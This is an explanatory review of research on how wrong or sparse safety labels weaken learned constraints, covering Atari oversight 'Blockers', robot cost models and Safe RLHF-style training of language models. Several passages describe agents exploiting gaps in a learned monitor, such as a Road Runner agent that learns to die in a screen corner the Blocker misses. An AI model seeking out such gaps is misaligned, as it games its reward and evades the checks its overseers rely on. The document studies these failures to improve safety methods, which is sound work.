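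Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, demonstrated the equivalent problem with rewards. A Q-learning agent moved around a small grid where four goal tiles each had a true reward of 0.9, and a fifth tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The agent spent almost all its time on the fifth tile, so after a million steps its average observed reward was 0.92 but its average true reward was 0.009.

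A different agent chose a tile at random from all those with a high enough observed reward, and stayed on it. Its true reward averaged 0.74 on the same grid, but varied a lot from run to run. One false tile among five that look good does limited damage to an agent that picks any of them, but ruins the results of an agent that always seeks the best-looking one.

Knowing that some states show false rewards doesn't necessarily help an agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some problems, an agent loses nearly all the reward it could have earned, even if it treats its observations only as evidence and knows that very few states can show false rewards. The agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the false reward.

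### Will the agent find the mislabelled state?

If each of n unsafe states has an independent chance β of a false-safe label, the chance that at least one has such a label is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

If each unsafe state independently has a 1% chance (β) of being labelled safe, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is 63% for 100 unsafe states and more than 99.99% for 1,000. If the errors cluster, as when one shadow hides ten stair cells, the constraint may have fewer gaps, but each will be larger.

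Many gaps are harmless because the agent has no reason to use them. The false tile in the grid attracted the agent with its inflated reward, whereas a false-safe label only removes the penalty for being in a state. The robot will cross a mislabelled stair cell on its shortest route but ignore one in an unused corner.

Suppose that entering one hazard in ten would earn the agent more than its best safe option. With 1,000 hazards and a β of 1%, the chance that at least one is both mislabelled and worth entering is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 63%. The proportion could well be higher than one in ten, since designers tend to add constraints where dangerous states are also rewarding.

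The agent also has to reach a gap in the labels while it is still learning. It will soon find one beside its usual route but may never find one behind a row of correctly labelled hazards, especially if a filter blocks the way. Other gaps require an unusual sequence of actions that random exploration produces only after millions of steps, so a short test can end before the agent finds them.

Finally, the agent must be able to exploit the gap repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues assume in their proof that an agent can reach any state and stay there, which they admit is rarely true in practice. A robot that falls down the stairs doesn't deliver its medicine, so it can learn from the lost reward to avoid a stair cell that the map marks as safe. If the robot frightens a patient on the way and still delivers on time, its reward doesn't change, so only a correct label can discourage it from frightening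 patients.

### A profitable way to die in Road Runner

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-documented example of an agent finding such a gap. The researchers wanted to know whether a person could prevent every serious mistake by an agent during training, and whether software could then take over from the person.

The researchers used three Atari video games. Losing a game harms nobody, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. An agent can avoid all of these events at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

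For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers acted as overseer, watching a slowed-down game and blocking any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. It also recorded every state and action and whether the overseer had blocked the action. The researchers used these records as unsafe-state labels to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer. They chose a low threshold for blocking, which means more false alarms but fewer missed catastrophes. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

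Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A filter can therefore work against an agent looking for gaps, at least when the forbidden region is as simple as a strip at the bottom of a screen.

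Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe, yet the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent's network gradually forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes after a long period without any. Its probability of taking a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent trained on correct labels can therefore still act unsafely if it forgets what it learned from them.

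Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying. If it loses a life at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker was supposed to prevent this, and deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames. The death rate then began to climb and eventually came close to that of an agent with no supervision. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't classify that position as dangerous.

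The death rate had also spiked a few times before then because the Blocker had other gaps. The agent didn't keep using those gaps because its score fell during the spikes.

### Did correcting the labels solve the problem?

The researchers checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without supervision, it was one in 200.

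Twenty minutes is too short to study 20,000 frames one by one, at 0.06 seconds each. The researchers describe a faster procedure in an appendix. They reviewed whole episodes and picked out individual frames where the Blocker's output differed from the label. They cleaned the Space Invaders labels the same way, so the perfect result in that game also came from corrected data.

Saunders and colleagues report no control run in which they retrained the Blocker on the uncorrected labels, so their result doesn't show that wrong labels caused 95% of the deaths. Retraining a network can change its mistakes even when the data stay the same, because training normally starts from new random values. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found different weaknesses in an even earlier Blocker. Retraining alone might have closed the gap in the corner or moved it somewhere the agent didn't explore. The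 death rate would then have fallen sharply even without the corrections, because it depends so much on whether the agent finds one gap that increases its reward.

The paper also doesn't report how many labels were wrong or which kinds of frames they were on. The researchers suspect that the Blocker failed because the top of the screen looked different from other positions. If no training frame showed a death there, the problem was a missing label rather than a wrong one.

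Correcting labels elsewhere could still have helped by letting the researchers use a lower threshold. Suppose the overseer blocked a harmless action by mistake. A threshold low enough to catch every frame marked as a catastrophe would then also block many similar-looking harmless actions, perhaps too many for the agent to learn the game. The researchers would have to raise the threshold, which would let some real deaths through.

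A convincing test would involve training several Blockers on the original labels and several on the corrected ones, then running each against new agents for well over 16 million frames. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) discusses the same approach for drones and ground robots, but mainly repeats the objection that it takes too much human supervision.

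### Noisy labels in simulated robots and cars

Low and colleagues ran a controlled test of label noise with a different kind of constraint. Their labels record whether a run has stayed within a hidden cost limit up to a certain point. A network learns from these labels which steps make a violation more likely, and the agent must keep the predicted chance of an acceptable run at about 90% or higher. The researchers flipped 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random and measured the true cost, which should stay at or below 25. Each training run used 1,000 labelled runs of the robot.

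| Simulated robot | True cost at 0% / 5% / 10% / 20% noise | Reward at 0% noise | Reward at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 / 15.9 / 24.4 / 17.2 | 2,522 | 2,346 |
| Hopper | 18.0 / 33.9 / 27.3 / 49.0 | 1,426 | 1,310 |
| AntRun | 23.0 / 21.0 / 18.8 / 25.8 | 494 | 310 |
| CarRun | 21.4 / 17.8 / 11.7 / 27.4 | 566 | 457 |

Low and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit at noise levels up to 10%. This is fair for three of the robots, but Hopper, a one-legged robot, exceeded the limit at every level of added noise. The averages are also uncertain because repeated training gave very different results. For Hopper at 20% noise, the standard deviation was 55, larger than the average.

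The lost reward has at least two possible explanations. Low and colleagues point out that their constraint becomes stricter when the network's predictions vary more, as they do with noisy labels. The 90% requirement may also contribute. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, even a perfectly safe run has only an 80% chance of being labeled "acceptable". A network that learned those labels accurately would never predict a 90% chance, so the agent would again face a limit that no policy can meet.

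This test provides little evidence about agents that exploit errors that persist. The program keeps collecting labels on the agent's latest behaviour, so if the agent starts exploiting an error, most of the new labels will correctly mark its runs as unsafe. The Road Runner Blocker, by contrast, never received labels from the period when the agent was waiting in the corner.

An agent can also satisfy a learned limit and break the real one when all its labels are correct. Li and colleagues trained agents with a standard cost model that learns from comparisons between runs and from safe-or-unsafe labels. On all three navigation tasks, the agents ended up close to the learned limit but well over the true one:

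| Task | True cost limit | True cost | Runs the cost model classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 85% |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 84% |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 82% |

The researchers blame the violations on runs in which one accident leads to another. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few runs have very high costs. The label "unsafe" doesn't record how bad a run was, and the cost model underestimated the cost of these runs, which made the average cost look acceptable. The same type of model also led to violations in two simulated highway tasks.

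Li and colleagues changed the training to raise the estimated costs of unsafe runs. On the Button task, their cost model classified 80% of runs correctly instead of 82%, yet the agent's true cost was 37.5, within the limit. A cost model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave under it.

The researchers found that the distance between the distributions of learned and true costs, which is zero when the two match, was a better guide to how close an agent would end to the true limit. On the Goal task, their own method had a distance of 16.8 and ended 1.5 units from the limit, while the standard model had a distance of 42.7 and ended 6.9 units from it.

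When the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels, the distance for their own method rose from 16.8 to 82.8 on the Goal task, slightly worse than the standard model's 79.6. On a driving task with a blocked road, their method's distance rose only from 5.9 to 9.4. They suggest that lane lines and minimum distances between cars make the boundary of safe driving easier to learn than the boundary on an open floor. For this noise test, they report only the distances, not how agents behaved under the noisy cost models. A distance of 82.8 suggests that an agent would end up far from the true limit, but it doesn't show whether the agent would be reckless or overcautious.

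## What if labels are few or cover only whole episodes?

Labelling more of what the agent does could close some of the gaps in a constraint, but it takes time. Developers can try to use fewer labels, or ask for one label on a long stretch of behaviour, though both make each wrong label more harmful.

### Why safer agents make labels more expensive

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time a person needs to collect enough labels to train a blocker:

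labelling time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 attempted catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

That agent was a beginner that kept steering into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

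0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 ≈ 110 days

That is 110 days of continuous work, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to teach a network to recognise a strip at the bottom of a screen. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, a speed Saunders and colleagues doubt a person can beat, the job would take two weeks of continuous work.

A safer agent produces fewer examples of danger, so an agent that learns quickly can take more work to oversee than one that learns slowly. Developers may still want a blocker, because good behaviour in one environment may not carry over to another.

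The "unsafe" labels also become less accurate when the agent is more careful, as in the example with a million states. Suppose the overseer catches every attempted catastrophe but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe observations. With the beginner, this adds about 20 false "unsafe" labels to the 120 correct ones, so 86% of the "unsafe" labels are right. With the careful agent, it adds about 12,000 false labels, so only 1% are right.

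Hazards that are hard to reach have the same effect. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated in 2017 that an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. At the Pong overseer's pace, watching those frames would take about two and a half years.

They suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator. They also suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger and calling the overseer back when the agent reaches somewhere unfamiliar. If the program that decides when to call fails to recognise a new hazard as unfamiliar, the agent will meet that hazard with nobody watching.

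### One verdict for a whole episode

An evaluator can also judge a whole episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish. In Chirra and colleagues' simpler tasks, an episode lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, and the evaluator gave it a single label, "unsafe" if it contained any unsafe state. The evaluator judged about 650 to 4,200 episodes per task.

Their harder tasks needed a label for every step. In one, a simulated robot had to reach targets while avoiding small obstacles. It touched the obstacles so briefly that a label for the whole episode revealed little about what had gone wrong. The evaluator labelled 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 7.9 million steps. At 0.8 seconds per step, a person would need 73 days without a break to do the same. Marking stretches of video instead of single steps would be faster, but somebody would still have to watch the video.

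The driving tasks also needed labels for single steps, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long stretch would have been labeled unsafe. If all episodes get the same label, the labels can't be used to identify which states made an episode unsafe.

The obvious way to learn from episode verdicts is to estimate each step's chance of being safe and multiply the estimates together. With 1,000 steps at 99% each, the product is only about 0.004%, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead copy the episode's verdict to every state in it and train an ordinary classifier on the copies. (Strictly, they label each pair of a state and an action.) The classifier's best estimate for a state is then

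chance of being safe = appearances in episodes labelled safe / all appearances

Copying an episode's label to every state in it creates wrong labels even if the evaluator is perfect. A harmless state is labeled "unsafe" whenever it appears in an unsafe episode, so it can receive both labels across episodes. An unsafe state is always labeled "unsafe" because its presence makes the whole episode unsafe. The flip rate for harmless states, α, is therefore above zero, while the flip rate for unsafe states, β, is zero.

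### A five-state example

Suppose the hospital robot moves between five places: the dock, the landing, the stairs, the corridor and the ward. Only the stairs are unsafe. The robot makes ten trips:

- On two trips it goes from the dock across the landing and the stairs to the ward.
- On three trips it crosses the landing, then takes the corridor to the ward.
- On five trips it takes the corridor all the way.

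The evaluator should call the first two trips unsafe and the other eight safe. The table shows the estimates when the evaluator does this and when it wrongly calls one of the two stair trips safe. The method assigns a cost of 1 to any state with an estimate below 50%.

| Place | Estimate with correct verdicts | Estimate after one false-safe verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
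| Landing | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Stairs | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Corridor | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Ward | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

With correct verdicts, only the stairs get a cost, because the robot also crosses the landing on safe trips. If it had crossed the landing on only one safe trip, the landing would score 1 out of 3 and get a cost too.

Chirra and colleagues prove that their learned cost never understates a policy's true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that every state appears somewhere in the feedback and that no unsafe state ever appears in an episode labelled safe. A single unsafe episode wrongly labelled safe breaks the second assumption. In the example, the figure for the stairs rises to exactly 50% and they no longer carry a cost, so the robot may cross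 them on every trip.

More trips reduce this risk if the evaluator's mistakes are random. If the evaluator has a 10% chance of missing each stair crossing, the chance that the stairs end up with no cost is 19% after two trips that cross them, 2.8% after three and 0.2% after ten. The risk is highest for rare hazards because they appear in the fewest episodes. Extra trips don't help if the evaluator always overlooks quick crossings.

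A false-unsafe verdict affects more states than a false-safe one. If the evaluator wrongly calls one of the trips across the landing and along the corridor unsafe, the landing falls to 2 out of 5 and becomes off limits. In an episode of 1,000 safe steps, one false-unsafe verdict produces 1,000 wrong labels, while a false-safe verdict on an unsafe episode mislabels only the unsafe steps.

The proof also describes an ideal classifier, and real networks fall short of it. In one task with a limit of zero, the agent broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps even though all the verdicts were correct. A comparison agent that knew the true costs broke it on 0.4% of steps in its best run.

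### Errors that fresh labels can correct

Chirra and colleagues save labels by showing the evaluator only episodes that contain enough states the evaluator hasn't seen before. Requests for labels stop as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. In one comparison, this method worked better with about 1,950 episodes than random selection did with a budget of 2,000.

The choice of episodes also affects which errors last. When the training program kept only recent feedback, the agents became too cautious. Chirra and colleagues suggest that an agent avoids any region whose danger the cost model overestimates, so nobody collects the labels that would correct the mistake. If the model underestimates the danger, the agent enters the region and gets new labels.

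False-safe errors should therefore be easier to correct than false-unsafe ones, as long as somebody keeps labelling. But if the system requests labels only for unfamiliar states, a state becomes familiar through repeated visits, whatever its label. If the evaluator labels a hazard safe early on, later visits may be too familiar to trigger another request.

### Finding the step that caused the violation

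Low and colleagues' method, TraCeS, tries to find the steps responsible for a bad verdict. Its network follows a run step by step and estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. This estimate can only stay the same or fall, and each fall becomes a cost:

cost of a step = −ln(probability after the step / probability before it)

For one of the hospital robot's trips over the stairs, the estimates might be:

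| Step | Probability that the run is still acceptable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dock | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Crosses the landing | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Enters the stairs | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Reaches the ward | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The landing has a cost near zero, even though it belongs to an unacceptable run, because it also appears in acceptable runs in the network's training data. The costs add up to −ln 0.39, or 0.94. To keep the predicted share of acceptable runs at 90% or more, training limits the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

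In most of the tests, the network got more than one verdict per run. On the longer tasks it received one every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps had 50. A person could supply all 50 by marking the point where the run first became unacceptable, since a violation can't be undone. Low and colleagues also tried a single verdict at the end of each run, and used 5,000 labelled runs instead of 1,000 to compensate. The limit on the true cost was again 25:

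| Simulated robot | True cost with regular verdicts, 1,000 runs | True cost with one final verdict, 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 6.2 |

When each run received only a final verdict, two of the four robots exceeded the limit, even with five times as many labelled runs. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had a standard deviation of 51.6, so some of the trained agents must have been far over the limit.

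With regular verdicts, 1,000 labelled runs were enough to keep the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks tested. But the agents earned less reward than they did with more labels. A simulated walker, for example, earned 1,657 points, compared with 2,211 when the program could label about 5,700 runs. The network also had a head start from training on labelled runs in an existing dataset.

The choice of runs to label also mattered. Low and colleagues label the runs for which the network's cost estimate is most uncertain. When they instead labeled 1,000 runs picked at random, the average cost rose to about 31 on two of the tasks.

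Regular verdicts also make the label-noise test from the previous section easier than it looks. The researchers flipped each verdict independently. Suppose a run becomes unacceptable halfway through, so that 25 "acceptable" verdicts should be followed by 25 "unacceptable" ones. If 20% of them flip, about five in each half are wrong, but the change in the middle is still easy to see. A person who overlooks the accident would get all 25 later verdicts wrong, leaving a consistent record of 50 "acceptable" verdicts. The test is therefore better evidence about errors from a flickering sensor than about errors from an evaluator who misses an accident.

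### Comparing two runs

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator picks the safer of two runs and also says whether each is safe. The cost model gives each run an estimated cost C and predicts the evaluator's choice from the difference:

P(evaluator prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₂ − C₁))

A verdict of "safe" is treated as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the safety limit, which has a C of 0. If the model gives an unsafe run a C of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the evaluator calls the run unsafe. Training then raises C by an amount proportional to the remaining 27%.

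To stop this standard model from underestimating very dangerous runs, Li and colleagues subtract a margin δ from C before predicting an "unsafe" verdict. With a δ of 1, the predicted chance of that verdict for the same run is only 50%, so training pushes the run's estimated cost up almost twice as hard. On the Goal task, where the limit was 20, the agent's true cost fell from 28.1 with no margin to 27.5 with a δ of 0.1, 18.5 with a δ of 1 and 16.5 with a δ of 2.

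While the agent trains, the program adjusts δ so that the model classifies the same share of runs as unsafe as the evaluator does. Wrong labels would skew this adjustment. If 20% of runs are unsafe and the evaluator misses 30% of those, the program would adjust δ so that the model classifies only 14% of runs as unsafe.

Li and colleagues' noise test also covered levels below 30%. The table gives the distance between the learned and true cost distributions:

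| Task and method | No noise | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, with margin | 16.8 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 82.8 |
| Goal, standard model | 42.7 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 79.6 |
| Blocked road, with margin | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Blocked road, standard model | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

On the Goal task, the method with the margin is clearly better than the standard model at 5% and 10% noise but is no longer ahead at 30%. It also deteriorates faster, with its distance more than doubling at 10% noise while the standard model's grows by 41%.

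These figures measure how well the cost models fit the true costs, not how often agents broke the real limit. With clean labels on the Goal task, agents ended further from the limit when the distance was larger. If the same pattern held under noise, the method with the margin would end about 3 units above or below the limit at 5% noise and about 6 at 10%.

The blocked-road task is a reason to distrust even that estimate. With clean labels, the two methods had almost the same distance (5.9 and 6.0), but the agent trained with the margin stayed within the limit while the one trained with the standard model consistently exceeded it. The noise test also has no error bars, and the paper doesn't say whether the safe-or-unsafe verdicts were noisy or only the comparisons.

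### Labels collected before training

Li and colleagues collect most of their labels before the agent starts to train. Of 20,000 queries to the evaluator, 18,000 concern recorded runs and only 2,000 concern the agent's own behaviour. When the cost model learned only from recorded runs, the agent ended with a true cost of 22.7 against a limit of 20 on the Goal task, and 37.5 against 35 on a box-pushing task. With the later labels, the costs were 18.5 and 34.9, both within the limits. As the agent changes, it reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, where the cost model has to extrapolate.

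The recorded runs also came from an agent trained on the true cost function. Developers who need labels because they have no cost function can't produce such runs. They would have to record a less suitable agent, whose runs might include fewer cases near the safety limit.

### A proof that needs a perfect labeller

Bennett and colleagues' 2022 algorithm requests few labels and provably keeps the agent from taking any unsafe action while it learns. With high probability, the agent ends up with a nearly optimal safe policy. The algorithm uses the cautious approach from the new hospital wing example, in which the robot acts only where every rule that still fits the labels allows it.

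The proof assumes that the true rule is among those the algorithm considers, that the agent always has a known safe action to fall back on, and that every label is correct. To see why the last assumption matters, suppose the hospital robot must stay at least k cells from the stairs, where k is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the true value is 3. Each label marks a cell at some distance as safe or unsafe. Four labels are always enough to find k if the robot chooses well which distances to ask about.

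Suppose the labeller wrongly calls a cell at distance 2 safe. The algorithm discards every rule with a k of 3 or more, including the true one. The remaining rules, with a k of 1 or 2, all classify distance 2 as safe, so the robot may go there. Because these rules give the same answer, the algorithm won't request another label at that distance. A false-unsafe label at distance 6 would permanently keep the robot at least seven cells away.

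If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among four labels is 34%. The algorithm needs so few labels because it never checks the same point twice, which also means it can't recover from a wrong label. A version that discards a rule only after several conflicts could tolerate more errors, but it would need more labels, and its safety guarantee would hold only with some probability.

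Even with perfect labels, the guarantee is hard to use in practice. Chirra and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet adapted the algorithm to complex environments and that labels for single states are expensive to collect from people.

### Scripts in place of people

Most of this evidence comes from simulated labellers. Chirra and colleagues used a script that read the true cost function, as did Li and colleagues in their robot and car experiments. Both teams acknowledge that they have not yet tested their methods on real human feedback, which is noisy. Low and colleagues' main experiments also used scripted labels. In the Atari experiments, however, two of the researchers did the labelling themselves.

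A script checks every run in full against the same safety limit. When researchers add noise, they flip labels at random, so the errors don't cluster on hard cases as human errors often do.

Low and colleagues ran one small test with a human annotator, who watched HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. They trained three agents with each method, using 100 labelled runs per agent, and the annotator then judged new runs without knowing which method had produced them. The agents stayed upright in 67% of runs with TraCeS, 50% with Chirra and colleagues' method and 33% with a simpler baseline.

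The ranking is uncertain because each method had only three agents, and these differed widely. The agents also got no reward for running, so staying upright was their only aim and no agent could gain by exploiting a wrong label. Falls are also easy to recognise, so they are much simpler to label than risky overtakes. Even so, the best method's agents fell in a third of their runs.

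## What do wrong labels do to language models trained under a safety constraint?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both usefulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and makes safety a constraint. Several later methods build on it, so it is a good example for tracing how a wrong label affects training.

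### How Safe RLHF sets the border

Crowdworkers check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and label the answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They also compare answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, they rank a detailed answer above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

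The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe labels together. It gives each answer a score C, and training minimises

loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

where answer 1 is the one that the rater ranked as more harmful, s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other two are small when unsafe answers score above zero and safe answers below it, which makes zero the border between safe and unsafe. Li and colleagues' robot experiments treated safety labels in the same way.

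The labels are needed to set that border because comparisons alone can't determine where "unsafe" begins. Adding 5 to every score would leave the comparison term unchanged. The comparisons matter too. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the language model's harmlessness improved much less.

The raters agreed on 66.53% of the safety judgements. If that figure refers to the harm comparisons and raters err independently, each rater picks the wrong answer about 21% of the time. Even a perfect cost model would then match a single rater in only about 79% of comparisons. The trained cost models matched in 70% to 76%.

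### Two wrong labels

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. The cost model currently gives a refusal a score of −2 and a harmful answer +2. A rater ranks the two correctly but gives one of them the wrong safety label. Training moves each score in proportion to the slope of the loss:

| | Refusal labelled unsafe | Harmful answer labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | −2 | +2 |
| Push that a correct label would give | −0.12 | +0.12 |
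| Push from the wrong label | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Push from the correct comparison | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Score at which the pushes balance | +1 | −1 |

The last row holds the other answer's score fixed. The wrong label pushes the score about seven times as hard as a correct one would, because the loss is steepest where the score and the label disagree most. The comparison still keeps the refusal's score below the harmful answer's, but is too weak to keep it on the safe side of zero. A false-safe label moves the harmful answer's score the other way, from the unsafe side of zero to the safe side.

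Both kinds of wrong label make the language model less safe. A false-unsafe label here increases the penalty for refusing, although such labels usually make an agent more cautious. False-unsafe labels on harmless answers, such as an explanation of how to kill weeds, cause over-refusal.

A cost model learns from many similar replies, so one wrong label rarely decides how it scores a reply. If a share α of similar refusals are wrongly labelled unsafe, and we ignore the comparisons, the best score for them is ln(α/(1 − α)), which is −4.6 when α is 1%, −2.2 when it is 10%, and zero when it is 50%. A kind of reply therefore crosses zero, the border between safe and unsafe, only when most of its labels are wrong, but a much smaller share of wrong labels still moves its score towards that border.

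### From a ban to an average

Dai and colleagues wanted C to be at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible replies, so they limited the average instead:

average C + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. In the hospital example, cost was never negative, and an average of zero amounted to a ban. Here safe replies have negative scores, which can offset harmful ones. With d at zero, nine refusals that score −1 make room for one harmful answer that scores +9.

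The sizes of the scores therefore matter, and label errors change them. Suppose d is 4 and every reply gets the best score for its kind, again ignoring the comparisons:

| Safe replies labelled unsafe (α) | Harmful replies labelled safe (β) | Safe score | Harmful score | Share of harmful replies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −4.6 | +4.6 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 10% | −4.6 | +2.2 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 1% | −2.2 | +4.6 | No model meets the limit |

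Random errors have much the same effect as they did on an average limit for robots.

Labelling errors that always affect the same kind of reply are worse than similar errors were for the robots. A mislabelled stair cell was only given a cost of zero. If most labels on some kind of harmful reply are wrong, the cost model gives those replies a negative score, which offsets the positive scores of other harmful replies and lets the language model produce more of them while still meeting the constraint.

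Even so, in Safe RLHF's own tests, the share of replies that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Each round included new replies and new labels, so raters could catch errors that the language model had begun to exploit. The cost model matched 95.62% of the test labels in the first round but about 85% in the next two.

### What a safety guarantee guarantees

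Meeting the limit in training doesn't ensure that a model will meet it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test in a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train the language model under a deliberately strict version of the limit, and score its replies to the reserved prompts. The model passes only if

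average cost + t × s/√m ≤ τ

where m is the number of replies, s the standard deviation of their costs, τ the limit, and t about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If it fails, the method returns "no solution found".

Suppose 1,000 replies have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, and τ is zero. The left side is about −0.1, so the language model passes. But if errors in the training data made the cost model score harmful replies too low, and accurate scores would have averaged +0.1, the language model should have failed. Testing 100,000 replies wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. The guarantee accounts for random variation in which prompts and replies are sampled, but it uses the learned cost as the definition of harm.

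HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on harm comparisons alone, so wrong safe-or-unsafe labels can't affect it, though wrong comparisons still can. But comparisons don't set a border between safe and unsafe. Unless developers calibrate the scores in some other way, a τ of zero has no clear connection to what people would call safe.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits average cost without retraining the language model. In one version, software generates several replies and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The theory assumes that the cost model is fixed and bounded, but not that it is correct. Choosing among replies can also make rare errors more common in the replies that are picked. If 2% of harmful replies get a cost that is far too low, a batch of 16 harmful replies contains at least one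 of them 28% of the time, and the software may well pick it because the low cost raises its score.

### Absolute labels and the 92% figure

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) attribute some of Safe RLHF's errors to its harm comparisons. Even when two replies are both safe, the comparison raises the harm score of one of them. They argue that enough of these increases can cause a correctly labelled safe reply to be scored as unsafe, because five replies produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels.

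Whether the most harmful safe reply's score rises depends on how often its label counts. Suppose five safe replies are compared with one another and all scores start at zero. The most harmful one gets an upward push of 0.5 from each of its four comparisons. If its label counts once, the label pushes the score down by only 0.5, so the score rises. But Dai and colleagues' formula includes both replies' labels in every comparison, so the label counts four times and the pushes cancel.

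Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model only on absolute labels, using 2,500 prompts with replies that people labelled safe or unsafe. Any reply that could assist malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user intends, so the same answer gets the same label whether a chemistry teacher or a poisoner asked for it. This rule settles many disputed cases in advance, but labellers can still make mistakes, and the data include no comparisons between replies that could counteract a wrong label.

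They report about 92% agreement with human judgements. That figure comes from the following test, in which each language model answered 1,000 prompts and human experts checked the replies that a cost model had passed as safe:

| Replies from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Experts said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 | 8 |
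| New method | New | 898 | 842 | 56 |
| New method | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 | 13 |

Experts confirmed that 1,556 (92%) of the 1,684 replies the new cost model passed were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model scores slightly higher on this measure, at 94%, but the new model passes far more of the safe replies. Safe RLHF's model wrongly flagged at least 628 of the 1,000 replies in the first set.

The 92% is also a poor guide to how many unsafe replies get through. The new model blocked 214 of Safe RLHF's replies. Even if all 214 were unsafe, it passed 72 of 286 unsafe replies, a β of 25%. For the new method's replies, the minimum β is 35% (56 of 158). If some of the blocked replies were safe, β was higher.

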